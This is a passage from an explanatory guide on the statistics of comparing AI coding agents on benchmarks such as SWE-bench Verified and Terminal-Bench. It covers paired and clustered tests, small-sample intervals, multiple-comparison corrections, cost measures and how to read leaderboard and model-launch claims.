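A permutation test must swap the system labels of all the runs on a task together, for the same reason that the bootstrap draws whole tasks. In Singh's comparison of two memory systems, each system ran three times on each of 60 hand-written tasks, and the permutation test used the 60 tasks as its units rather than the 180 runs per system.

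With one run per task, the full permutation test is identical to the exact McNemar test. With repeated runs, it also accounts for the size of each task's difference. Its main limitation is that it gives no interval, so a reader learns whether chance could explain the lead but not how large the lead might be.

### Tasks from the same repository

Resampling whole tasks still assumes that the tasks are independent, but tasks from one repository may not be. An agent that is good at Django tasks will tend to do well on all of them, so it has an advantage on a benchmark that includes many.

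SWE-bench Verified is very uneven in this respect. Its 500 tasks come from 12 repositories:

| Repository | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Django | 231 | 46.2% |
| SymPy | 75 | 15.0% |
| Sphinx | 44 | 8.8% |
| Matplotlib | 34 | 6.8% |
| scikit-learn | 32 | 6.4% |
| Astropy | 22 | 4.4% |
| xarray | 22 | 4.4% |
| pytest | 19 | 3.8% |
| Pylint | 10 | 2.0% |
| Requests | 8 | 1.6% |
| seaborn | 2 | 0.4% |
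| Flask | 1 | 0.2% |

Clustered standard errors allow for tasks that belong together. If d is the difference on a task and d̄ is the average over all n tasks, Miller's formula for a paired comparison is

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j (d_ic − d̄)(d_jc − d̄) ),

where c runs over the repositories, and i and j both run over the tasks in repository c. In practice, the team adds up the deviations from the average within each repository, squares each total, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by n. If the deviations in a repository point in different directions, they mostly cancel. If they all point the same way, the total is large and so is the standard error.

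Suppose the 100 tasks in the first example come from four repositories with 25 tasks each. At an average lead of 0.08 per task, A would be two tasks ahead in each repository.

| Repository | Only A solves | Only B solves | A's lead | Lead minus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | −2 | −4 |

The squares in the last column add up to 46, so the standard error is √46/100, or 6.8 points, compared with 4.65 without clustering. The interval widens to between −5.3 and 21.3 points.

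That correction is unreliable because it is based on only four numbers. If A had led by exactly two tasks in every repository, the last column would have been all zeros and the formula would have given a standard error of zero. A standard error from four equal clusters is typically wrong by about 40 percent. The usual adjustment is to multiply the standard error by √(4/3) and replace 1.96 with 3.18, the corresponding value from the t-distribution. The interval then runs from −17 to 33 points, which is too wide to be of much use.

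SWE-bench Verified has 12 repositories, but their sizes are so unequal that they provide about as much information as four equal ones. The effective number of clusters, commonly measured as one over the sum of the squared repository shares, is 3.9. Django also makes up nearly half of the average that its own tasks are compared with, which pulls its deviation towards zero and can make the clustered standard error too small.

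Lewis repeated the main comparisons with repositories as the units. The 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified came from 11 repositories. With the smallest context window, the modified harness led by 17.2 points, with a task-level interval from 10.7 to 23.7. Resampling repositories gave a narrower interval, from 9.6 to 20.1. Clustering normally widens an interval, so 11 unequal repositories are probably too few for the bootstrap. In a more cautious sign test, the modified harness did better in six repositories, worse in none and equally well in five (p = 0.031, or 0.0625 after a correction for testing six results). On SWE-bench Pro, it did better in all 11 repositories, which is much stronger evidence that the gain extends beyond a few projects.

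Clustering affects standard errors more on some benchmarks than on others. Miller reports that on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one (1.34 points against 0.44). Turkel and colleagues' 84 tasks share 11 game worlds, but resampling worlds instead of tasks raised the standard errors by only 6 percent on average.

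Whether a team needs the clustering correction depends on its claim. If the claim is about further issues from the same 12 projects, the repositories are fixed, and the bootstrap can resample tasks separately within each one. If it is about other Python projects, the correction is necessary, and SWE-bench Verified has too few projects for a precise estimate. In that case, the team can report A's lead in each repository and recalculate the overall lead without Django to see whether it came mostly from that project.

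### Small benchmarks

The intervals so far rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results has a roughly normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well this approximation holds with few questions. They simulated 80,000 benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions for models whose true accuracy they knew, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, the normal 95 percent interval for one model's accuracy contained it only 92.5 percent of the time. Coverage was lower still for smaller benchmarks and for paired comparisons of two models. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow.

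The 92.5 percent is an average over models of every ability, and the error is largest for solve rates near 0 or 100 percent. If an agent's true solve rate is 95 percent, a 95 percent interval based on the normal approximation and 100 tasks contains that rate only about 88 percent of the time. The approximation is therefore least reliable on benchmarks where the best agents score above 90 percent.

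At the extremes, the method breaks down completely. If an agent solves all 20 tasks in a benchmark, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100 to 100 percent. The bootstrap gives the same result because every resample contains only successes. The Wilson interval avoids this. With p̂ as the observed share of successes and z = 1.96, it is

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) )] / (1 + z²/n).

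For 20 successes out of 20, the 95 percent Wilson interval is 84 to 100 percent. Bowyer and colleagues recommend it for a single score, along with a simple Bayesian interval that gives almost the same answer.

A paired comparison fails in the same way when two agents solve exactly the same 20 tasks. Every difference is zero, so both the formula and the bootstrap give an interval from 0 to 0. A Bayesian analysis can handle this case by starting with a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before the data, and updating it with the results. If the prior treats all combinations of probabilities for the four outcomes (both solve, only A, only B, neither) as equally plausible, the 95 percent interval for the difference is −12 to 12 points.

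In the 100-task example, the same method gives an interval of −1.4 to 16.8 points, close to the ordinary paired interval, and a 95 percent probability that A is better. This probability reflects the same evidence as the p-value of 0.13, though it sounds more decisive. It counts only the direction of the difference and allows no chance that the agents are exactly equal. Significance in a two-sided test at the 5 percent level corresponds roughly to a probability of 97.5 percent, so 95 percent is not a significant result.

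Bowyer and colleagues propose a different Bayesian analysis for paired results, with a success rate for each model and a correlation between them. In their simulations, only the Bayesian intervals were accurate in small paired and clustered comparisons. Those simulations favoured the Bayesian methods, however, because the data came from the same distributions that the methods used as priors. In further simulations with mismatched priors, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than normal-approximation intervals and often did better.

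Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for an ordinary average over many questions, because the formula gives the same answer. He would keep it for complicated sampling schemes or measures. Bowyer and colleagues also accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions. A sample too small for the formula is usually too small for the bootstrap as well. The choice of method can matter for the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.1, but it rarely does for 500 tasks and mid-range scores.

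### Which method to use

| Method | Suitable for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation on task differences | Several hundred tasks or more, with many on which the agents differ | Too narrow with few tasks or scores near 0 or 100 percent |
| Percentile bootstrap over tasks | Ratios, medians and other measures without a simple formula | Also too narrow with few tasks |
| Studentized bootstrap over tasks | Skewed differences, with at least a moderate number of tasks | Unstable if some resamples have almost no variation |
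| Permutation test | A p-value from repeated runs on few tasks | Gives no interval by itself |
| Exact McNemar test | One run per task and few differing tasks | Cautious, and can't use repeated runs |
| Bayesian model | Small samples and extreme scores | Depends on the prior when data are scarce |
| Hierarchical model | Many runs grouped by task, repository or agent | Easy to misspecify |

In the studentized bootstrap, the team calculates the average and standard error of each resample, subtracts the original average from the resample's average, and divides the difference by the resample's standard error. The 10,000 results show how far estimates typically fall from the truth in units of their own standard error. The lower end of the interval is the original average minus the 97.5th percentile of these results times the original standard error. The upper end uses the 2.5th percentile instead,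 so the interval can be longer on one side than the other. Turkel and colleagues used this version for individual models' scores and the percentile version for comparisons between models.

### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model analyses the individual runs but includes the tasks and repositories they belong to. For a coding comparison, a basic version is

log-odds of success = overall level + agent + task + repository + agent × task.

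The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the run succeeds. The model estimates a separate effect for each task but pulls the estimates towards their average, most strongly for tasks with few runs. A task with two passes out of two would therefore get an estimated success rate below 100 percent.

The last term allows one agent to be better on some tasks and worse on others. Leaving it out forces A's advantage in log-odds to be the same on every task. Additional runs then make that advantage look increasingly certain, as they do when someone resamples individual runs. Generalising to new repositories would also require an agent × repository term.

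The agent effect is also hard to interpret directly. An advantage of 0.4 in log-odds raises the success rate from 50 to 60 percent on a medium task, but only from 95 to 96.6 percent on an easy one. To get a difference in pass@1, the team has to calculate each agent's predicted success rate on every task, average the rates for each agent, and subtract one average from the other.

NIST's report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), compares plain averages with generalised linear mixed models, the family that includes the equation above. These models can also estimate how difficult each task is and how much of the variation comes from each source. CAISI's summary adds that evaluators who report a plain average may leave unclear whether they mean accuracy on the benchmark itself or on the wider class of questions.

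A separate NIST draft, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark evaluations more generally. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft's practices are voluntary and fall into three stages, the last of which is analysing and reporting results.

The UK AI Security Institute has published *HiBayES*, software for the Bayesian version of these models. The *HiBayES* page says that agent evaluations involve more complex scenarios and more varied inputs than older question-and-answer tests. The software reads logs from the institute's Inspect evaluation system, and the institute intends it for people who have already explored their data and have candidate models in mind.

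Turkel and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model to find out which tasks best separated the AI models they tested. More than half of the model-task combinations had either no successes or no failures, which leaves little information about how hard those tasks are. The order of the tasks stayed the same under different priors, but the size of the estimates changed, so the team relied only on the order. For a comparison of two agents with the same number of runs on every task, the average of the per-task differences is easier to check and usually sufficient.

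### Partial scores and costs

Some outcomes have more than two values. Lewis also scored each patch by the share of originally failing tests that it fixed. On FeatureBench, a benchmark of larger programming features, each version of the harness solved 5 of 183 tasks with the largest context window, but the average partial score was 30.7 percent with the modified version and 23.9 percent with the basic one. The modified version scored higher on 61 tasks and lower on 26, with 96 ties, and a sign test gave p = 0.0002. The p-value was 0.096 when the units were repositories instead of tasks.

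A sign test counts how many tasks favour each agent but ignores by how much. This can be badly misleading for costs, which often include a few very expensive runs. In an invented comparison on ten tasks, A costs $1 on nine tasks and $41 on the tenth, while B costs $2 on every task. The sign test favours A by nine tasks to one, even though A costs $50 in total and B costs $20.

| Measure | Result |
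|---|---|
| Average cost per task | A $5.00, B $2.00 |
| Median cost per task | A $1.00, B $2.00 |
| Typical ratio, A to B (geometric mean) | 0.72 |
| Tasks on which A is cheaper | 9 of 10 (sign test, p = 0.02) |

A is cheaper on the typical task, but its total bill is two and a half times as high. A company that pays for all the runs needs the average cost, because multiplying it by the number of tasks gives the total bill. The median or the ratio suits someone estimating the cost of a typical task.

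To compute the geometric mean, the team takes the logarithm of A's cost divided by B's on each task, averages the logarithms, and converts the result back to a ratio. Costing half as much on one task and twice as much on another then cancel out. Lewis used this method for prompt tokens, which are a large part of an agent's cost. With the largest window, the modified harness used 7.2 percent fewer prompt tokens per turn than the basic one, with a 95 percent interval from 2.1 to 12.2 percent fewer. Per task, it used 4.1 percent fewer, but the interval ran from 14.4 percent fewer to 7.1 percent more. The saving per turn therefore doesn't establish a saving per task, which determines the bill.

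An average is hard to estimate by any method when the data include extreme values. When the team resamples the ten tasks above, 35 percent of the resamples leave out the $41 task, and A looks cheaper in all of those. The bootstrap interval runs from A costing $1 less per task to $11 more. Even this may be too narrow, because no resample can include a run more expensive than any the team has seen. Dropping the $41 run as an outlier would make the interval look precise, but the company would still have to pay for such runs. More tasks would help. A spending limit per run would also help, provided that both agents work under it and that runs stopped by the limit are counted as the plan specifies.

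The bootstrap is useful for measures such as cost per solved task. If A spends $154 in total and solves 70 tasks, while B spends $124 and solves 62, A's cost per solved task is $2.20 and B's is $2.00. Averaging the cost per success of individual tasks would not work, because that cost is undefined for any task an agent never solves. Instead, the team resamples whole tasks, totals each agent's costs and successes in every resample, and subtracts one agent's cost per solved task from the other's. If agents attempt each task more than once, the team first averages each agent's cost and success within each task.

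## Ranking several agents and reading published scores

A leaderboard with k agents contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so ten agents make 45 pairs and 26 agents make 325. If 26 agents were equally good and someone tested every pair at the 5 percent level, about 16 pairs would show a significant difference by chance.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Suppose four agents score 70.0, 69.4, 65.2 and 64.0 percent on the same tasks, and the difference between any two has a standard error of 2 points. The table lists the six pairs in order of p-value, with the thresholds for two common corrections.

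| Pair | Gap | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 6.0 | 0.003 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| B and D | 5.4 | 0.007 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| A and C | 4.8 | 0.016 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| B and C | 4.2 | 0.036 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| C and D | 1.2 | 0.55 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| A and B | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without a correction, the first four pairs are significant.

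The Holm method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next smallest with 0.05/5, and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Here that is the p-value for A and C, so only two pairs count as different. The method limits the chance of one or more false differences in the table to at most 5 percent.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method compares the i-th smallest of m p-values with 0.05 × i/m. It accepts every row up to and including the last one whose p-value is within its threshold, which here gives three pairs. On average, at most 5 percent of the differences it accepts are false. The standard proof doesn't strictly cover pairs that share an agent, but the method usually works well for them.

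Holm suits a company that will switch agents because of a single significant result, while Benjamini-Hochberg suits someone surveying a large leaderboard who can tolerate a few false positives. The number of tests to correct for depends on the question, so a developer who only wants to compare a new agent with five rivals has five tests, not the 15 possible among six agents. A single comparison needs no correction if it was chosen in advance, but it does if it was chosen because it looked promising.

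In the example, A is ahead of C and D after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, while B is ahead only of D. These results don't support dividing the agents into a top pair and a bottom pair, although the scores seem to group that way. A leaderboard can show this kind of uncertainty by giving each agent a range of ranks. The organisers resample the tasks, as in the task-level bootstrap, rank all the agents in every resample, and report the middle 95 percent of each agent's ranks.

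### What corrected comparisons have found

A 2026 analysis of public data from Terminal-Bench 2.0 compared all 325 pairs of 26 agents, using a task-level bootstrap and the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. It found no significant difference in 24 of the 25 pairs of adjacently ranked agents. The agents ranked 5th to 13th all scored between 62 and 67 percent. Across the whole leaderboard, however, 77 percent of pairs differed significantly. The benchmark can therefore distinguish strong agents from weak ones, but usually not agents with adjacent ranks.

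The data contained 52,104 runs, or about 22 per agent on each of the 89 tasks. With so many runs, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the small number of tasks. Treating every run as independent, as resampling runs instead of tasks does, would have made the confidence intervals about half as wide.

The analysis calls the pairs without a significant difference "statistically equivalent", but it did not test for equivalence, which would require a margin set in advance. Some of those pairs may differ by several points.

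It also found that across four harnesses, Claude Opus 4.5's scores spanned 15 points, three times the gap between 5th and 13th place, while Gemini 3 Pro's spanned only four. Any such range is partly due to chance, because it is the difference between the highest and lowest scores. If the difference between two harnesses' scores has a standard error of 2 points, the scores of four equally good harnesses will typically span about 3 points.

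The choice of measure can change how many pairs of agents differ significantly. In *UserSWE*, Wu and colleagues gave 11 agents the same 72 bug-fixing conversations and compared all 55 pairs using a permutation test with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Only five pairs differed significantly in how many tasks they solved on the first turn, and five in how many they solved at all. But 17 pairs differed significantly on a score that also rewards solving tasks in fewer turns. With a limit of five turns, an agent gets 1.0 for a solution on the first turn, 0.6 on the third, 0.2 on the fifth and 0 for no solution.

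The speed score separates more pairs partly because it distinguishes between successes that count equally on a pass-or-fail measure. It also supports a different claim, since an agent can be significantly ahead because it needs fewer turns, even if it solves no more tasks. A team that tried all three measures and reported the one with the largest number of significant pairs would need to correct for 165 tests instead of 55.

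Wu and colleagues emphasise that the ranking changes with the number of turns allowed. Fable 5.1 solved the most tasks on the first turn, and GPT-6 Astra solved the most by the eighth. The four agents with the best speed scores ranked in six different orders across the eight limits on turns. Some of these changes could easily be due to chance, since only four tasks separated the best and worst of the four by the eighth turn.

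A larger study, *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), produced clearer groups. It gave eight models 265 real code changes that had introduced security flaws. Each agent reviewed each change once and got credit only for explaining the cause of the flaw. The study compared all 28 pairs using exact McNemar tests with the Holm correction.

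| Group | Share of flaws found |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol, GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 | 78.1%, 76.2%, 74.7%, 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 59.2%, 55.8%, 55.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% |

No difference within a group was significant, and every difference between groups had a p-value below 0.001. The differences among the top four were not significant even without the correction. An average review cost an estimated $0.44 with Opus 5.5 and $3.20 with Grok 4.6, so a buyer choosing from that group might reasonably consider price, though Grok 4.6 could still be several points better.

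### The best score is usually too high

The top agent on a leaderboard is often both good and lucky. Suppose ten agents are equally good, and their scores have independent chance errors with a standard error of 2 points. On average, the highest score will be 1.54 standard errors, or about 3 points, above the true value, and the second-highest will be about 2 points above it. The leader will therefore be about one point ahead of the runner-up on average, even though the agents are equally good.

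The excess grows slowly with the number of agents, from about 1.1 points for the better of two to 2.3 for the best of five and 4 for the best of 26. If the agents really differ, the excess is usually smaller, because a weak agent is unlikely to finish first by luck.

The 2 points in this example cover only errors that differ between agents. If a benchmark happens to contain easy tasks, all the scores rise together, which doesn't favour any one agent.

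Selection also happens before a score reaches a leaderboard. Epoch AI's Terminal-Bench leaderboard lists only the best combination of model and harness for each model, although its chart shows all of them. A model tried in eight harnesses has more chances of a lucky score than one tried in two. If the harnesses are equally good and each score has an independent error of 2 points, the extra chances raise the model's best score by about 1.7 points on average. Choosing the best of several prompts, effort settings or versions has the same effect.

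Rerunning the winning agent removes most of this bias, provided the team reports the new score rather than the better of the two. If the agent won partly because the tasks suited it, the team also needs new tasks. An agent that led by 3 points through luck alone will, on average, lose that whole lead in a new comparison.

### Judging a gap from two numbers

Launch announcements and leaderboards rarely give results for individual tasks, so a reader usually can't do a paired calculation. Wang's rule of thumb for planning a study also helps here, because it needs only a typical score p and the number of tasks n:

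standard error of the difference ≈ √(p(1 − p)/n).

This is the same as the standard error of one score, because the gain from pairing roughly cancels the extra error from comparing two agents.

A simple model explains why. Suppose two similar agents have the same chance of solving any particular task, and most of these chances are close to 0 or 1. In Wang's version of the model, a single result has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the average chance of success. Half of this variance comes from differences between tasks and half from randomness in the run. Subtracting one agent's result from the other's on the same task removes the variation between tasks but includes the run-to-run variation of both agents, so the difference also has a variance of p(1 − p).

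Real agents also differ in which tasks they find hard, and the statistical model does not account for this. But Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the approximation worked well on most benchmarks.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the gap needed for significance at the 5 percent level. The table shows this gap in percentage points for one run per task. The benchmark sizes are those of Terminal-Bench 4.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1, SWE-bench Verified and the public part of SWE-bench Pro.

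| Typical score | 66 tasks | 89 tasks | 500 tasks | 731 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.1 | 10.4 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| 70% (or 30%) | 11.1 | 9.5 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 90% (or 10%) | 7.2 | 6.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

A gap therefore has to be about 4 points with 500 tasks and scores near 70 percent, and about 10 points with 89 tasks and scores near 65 percent.

In the code-review study, Grok 4.6 led Opus 5.5 by 4.1 points on 265 tasks. The approximation requires 5.1 points for significance, so the lead is not significant, which matches the result of the exact test. The corresponding 95 percent interval runs from about 1 point in favour of Opus 5.5 to 9 points in favour of Grok 4.6.

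The approximation amounts to assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two agents' results. With 500 tasks and scores near 70 percent, the required gap would be 4.8 points if the correlation were 0.3 and 3.1 points if it were 0.7. The approximation also ignores any similarity between tasks from the same repository. A gap close to the threshold is therefore best treated as inconclusive.

Running each task several times reduces the required gap, but only the part that comes from run-to-run variation. With five runs per task, the required gap on 89 tasks falls from 10 points to about 5 if the agents find similar tasks hard, or about 6.5 if they have different strengths.

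A reader who picks the largest gap on a leaderboard also needs to correct for the other pairs they could have picked. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so the strictest Holm threshold is 0.05/45, or about 3.3 standard errors instead of 1.96. For single runs on 500 tasks, this raises the required gap from 4 to about 6.7 points.

### Reading a leaderboard

Published margins can make the order of a leaderboard look more certain than it is. Snorkel AI's archived *Terminal-Bench 2.0* page gives 95 percent intervals for the top ten agents and states that "rank order is real", although the gaps are smaller than they look. But the first two agents scored 84.7 ± 2.1 and 84.5 ± 2.6, which is no evidence that the first is better. Lower down, two pairs of agents have tied scores but different ranks.

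Checking whether two intervals overlap is also a poor test for a significant difference. Two scores with margins of 2.1 points have overlapping intervals until they are 4.2 points apart, but if their errors are independent, a gap of √(2.1² + 2.1²), or about 3 points, is already significant.

Like the margins on version 4.0, these margins cover only variation between runs. The 445 runs consisted of five on each of 89 tasks. Even if each run had been on a different task, the margin for a score of 84.7 percent would be 3.3 points instead of 2.1. Wang considers such intervals incorrect unless the claim is only about the tasks tested.

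On Terminal-Bench 4.1, the current version, Snorkel AI lists Copilot Fusion first with 71.2 percent, followed by Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 with 65.8 percent each. The lead is 5.4 points on 66 tasks. By the rule of thumb, it would need to be about 11 points with one run per task, or about 6 to 7 points with the benchmark's usual five runs. The lead is too small in either case, even before correcting for having chosen the top agent.

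The narrower claim has better support. If the scores have margins like the 3.1 points given for Opus 5.5 on version 4.0, a difference of 4.4 points would be significant for these 66 tasks alone. Copilot Fusion may therefore be better on this benchmark but not on similar work. The rows can also differ in setup. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* page notes that each harness has its own effort setting, which is not part of Terminal-Bench, and that total costs and token counts are not adjusted for it.

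A leaderboard that uses one harness removes part of that problem, but its scores are still uncertain. Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran the top four models on its *Terminal-Bench 2.1* leaderboard in Terminus 2. On 1 October 2026, Opus 5.5 scored 87.64 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 87.27 percent. These percentages are consistent with 234 and 233 successes in 267 runs, three on each of the 89 tasks, which would mean that first and second place differ by one successful run.

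Some leads remain significant after all these allowances for chance. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives Fable 5 a score of 65.5 ± 6.2 percent and Opus 4.8 45.3 ± 6.3 percent. Even if we treat the two errors as independent, a gap of about 9 points would be significant, and the actual gap is 20. The next three agents scored 41.5, 41.3 and 40.8 percent with similar margins of error, so their order means almost nothing.

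### Reading a model launch

In September 2026, four companies announced scores on the coding benchmark DeepSWE: 75.4 percent for Muse Spark 1.3, 74.1 for GPT-6 Astra, 73.7 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 67.4 for Fable 5.1. Marie points out that no single experiment produced these scores. Google and Meta took their competitors' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, OpenAI's table repeated a row of four comparison scores from Anthropic's announcement.

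Copying a score can be reasonable if the source is clear and the test conditions match. But the rule of thumb accounts only for chance variation, so it can't show whether the conditions match. The top three scores here are too close to rank anyway. A gap of 1.7 points near 74 percent would need about 2,600 tasks to be significant with one run each.

Scores published by two model makers can put the same models in a different order. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) shows scores from OpenAI and Anthropic on Terminal-Bench 2.1. In OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.5 leads Fable 5 by 88.0 to 83.4 percent. In Anthropic's tests with the mini-SWE-agent harness, Fable 5 leads by 84.3 to about 81 percent. GPT-5.5 also has two scores on the official Terminal-Bench leaderboard, and its four scores on this version of the benchmark span almost ten points.

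A more recent launch shows how to combine these checks. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented Astra as a model for the hardest projects and Sol as a cheaper one for everyday work. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) lists several of the company's comparisons. The last column below gives the number of tasks needed for each gap to be significant, assuming one run per task and scores near 50 percent, where the most tasks are needed.

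| Comparison | Gap | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra over GPT-6 Astra, Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 9 points | About 120 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra over Fable 5.2, Agents' Last Exam | 5.5 points | About 320 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra over GPT-6.2 Sol, FrontierCode 2.0 | At most 0.5 points | About 38,000 |

FrontierCode 2.0 is the only coding benchmark of the three. Its result doesn't show that Astra is a better coder than Sol, but without an interval it doesn't show that they are equally good either. The cost difference is more informative, since Sol cost about a fifth as much as Astra and chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

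A further problem with the comparison on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, is that Fable 5.2's results left out nine tasks that a fallback model had answered, as OpenAI noted. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards that its twin, Mythos, lacks. When these safeguards stop Fable from answering, a weaker model may answer instead.

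Suppose an agent answers 91 of a benchmark's 100 tasks itself and solves 42 of them, while a fallback model answers the other nine. The agent's score is 46 percent if those nine don't count, 42 percent if they count as failures, and up to 51 percent if the fallback model's successes count. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that, for the earlier Fable 5, Artificial Analysis included the fallback answers, which covered about 8 percent of its tasks, while Vals AI published two sets of scores, one with the fallback answers.

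Snorkel AI also lists scores for version 1.1 of Agents' Last Exam, with GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5 percent and Fable 5.2 at 46.9 percent. Astra leads by 0.6 points here, compared with 5.5 in the other comparison. The two comparisons may use different versions, measures or effort settings. Until a reader knows which of these differ, neither figure is a reliable estimate of Astra's advantage.

### Questions to ask, in order

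The first four questions concern problems that more tasks or runs can't repair, so they come before any arithmetic.

1. **Did the agents attempt the same tasks in the same version of the benchmark?** If so, one agent can't have led because it had an easier set.
2. **Did they have the same harness, effort, time limit and tools?** A yes rules out the setup as the cause. For a comparison of finished products, the harness may differ, but the limits and outside help should not.
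3. **Did the same rules apply to refusals, fallbacks, crashes and missing tasks?** This rules out a lead that comes from what each percentage leaves out.
4. **Has anyone checked the tasks for faulty tests and leaked solutions?** A good audit makes it unlikely that one agent gained from knowing the answers or matching a test's unstated details.
5. **Is the gap bigger than the rule of thumb requires?** If it is, luck in the runs and in the choice of tasks is an unlikely explanation.
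6. **How many agents, settings and measures could have produced the headline?** If there was only one planned comparison, selection can't have inflated the result. Otherwise, the reader should look for a correction or new runs.
7. **Would a gap of this size change a decision?** This rules out switching agents for a real but useless improvement.

GPT-5.5 leads Fable 5 by 88.0 to 83.4 percent, but the order reverses when both models run in mini-SWE-agent, so the lead fails the second question.
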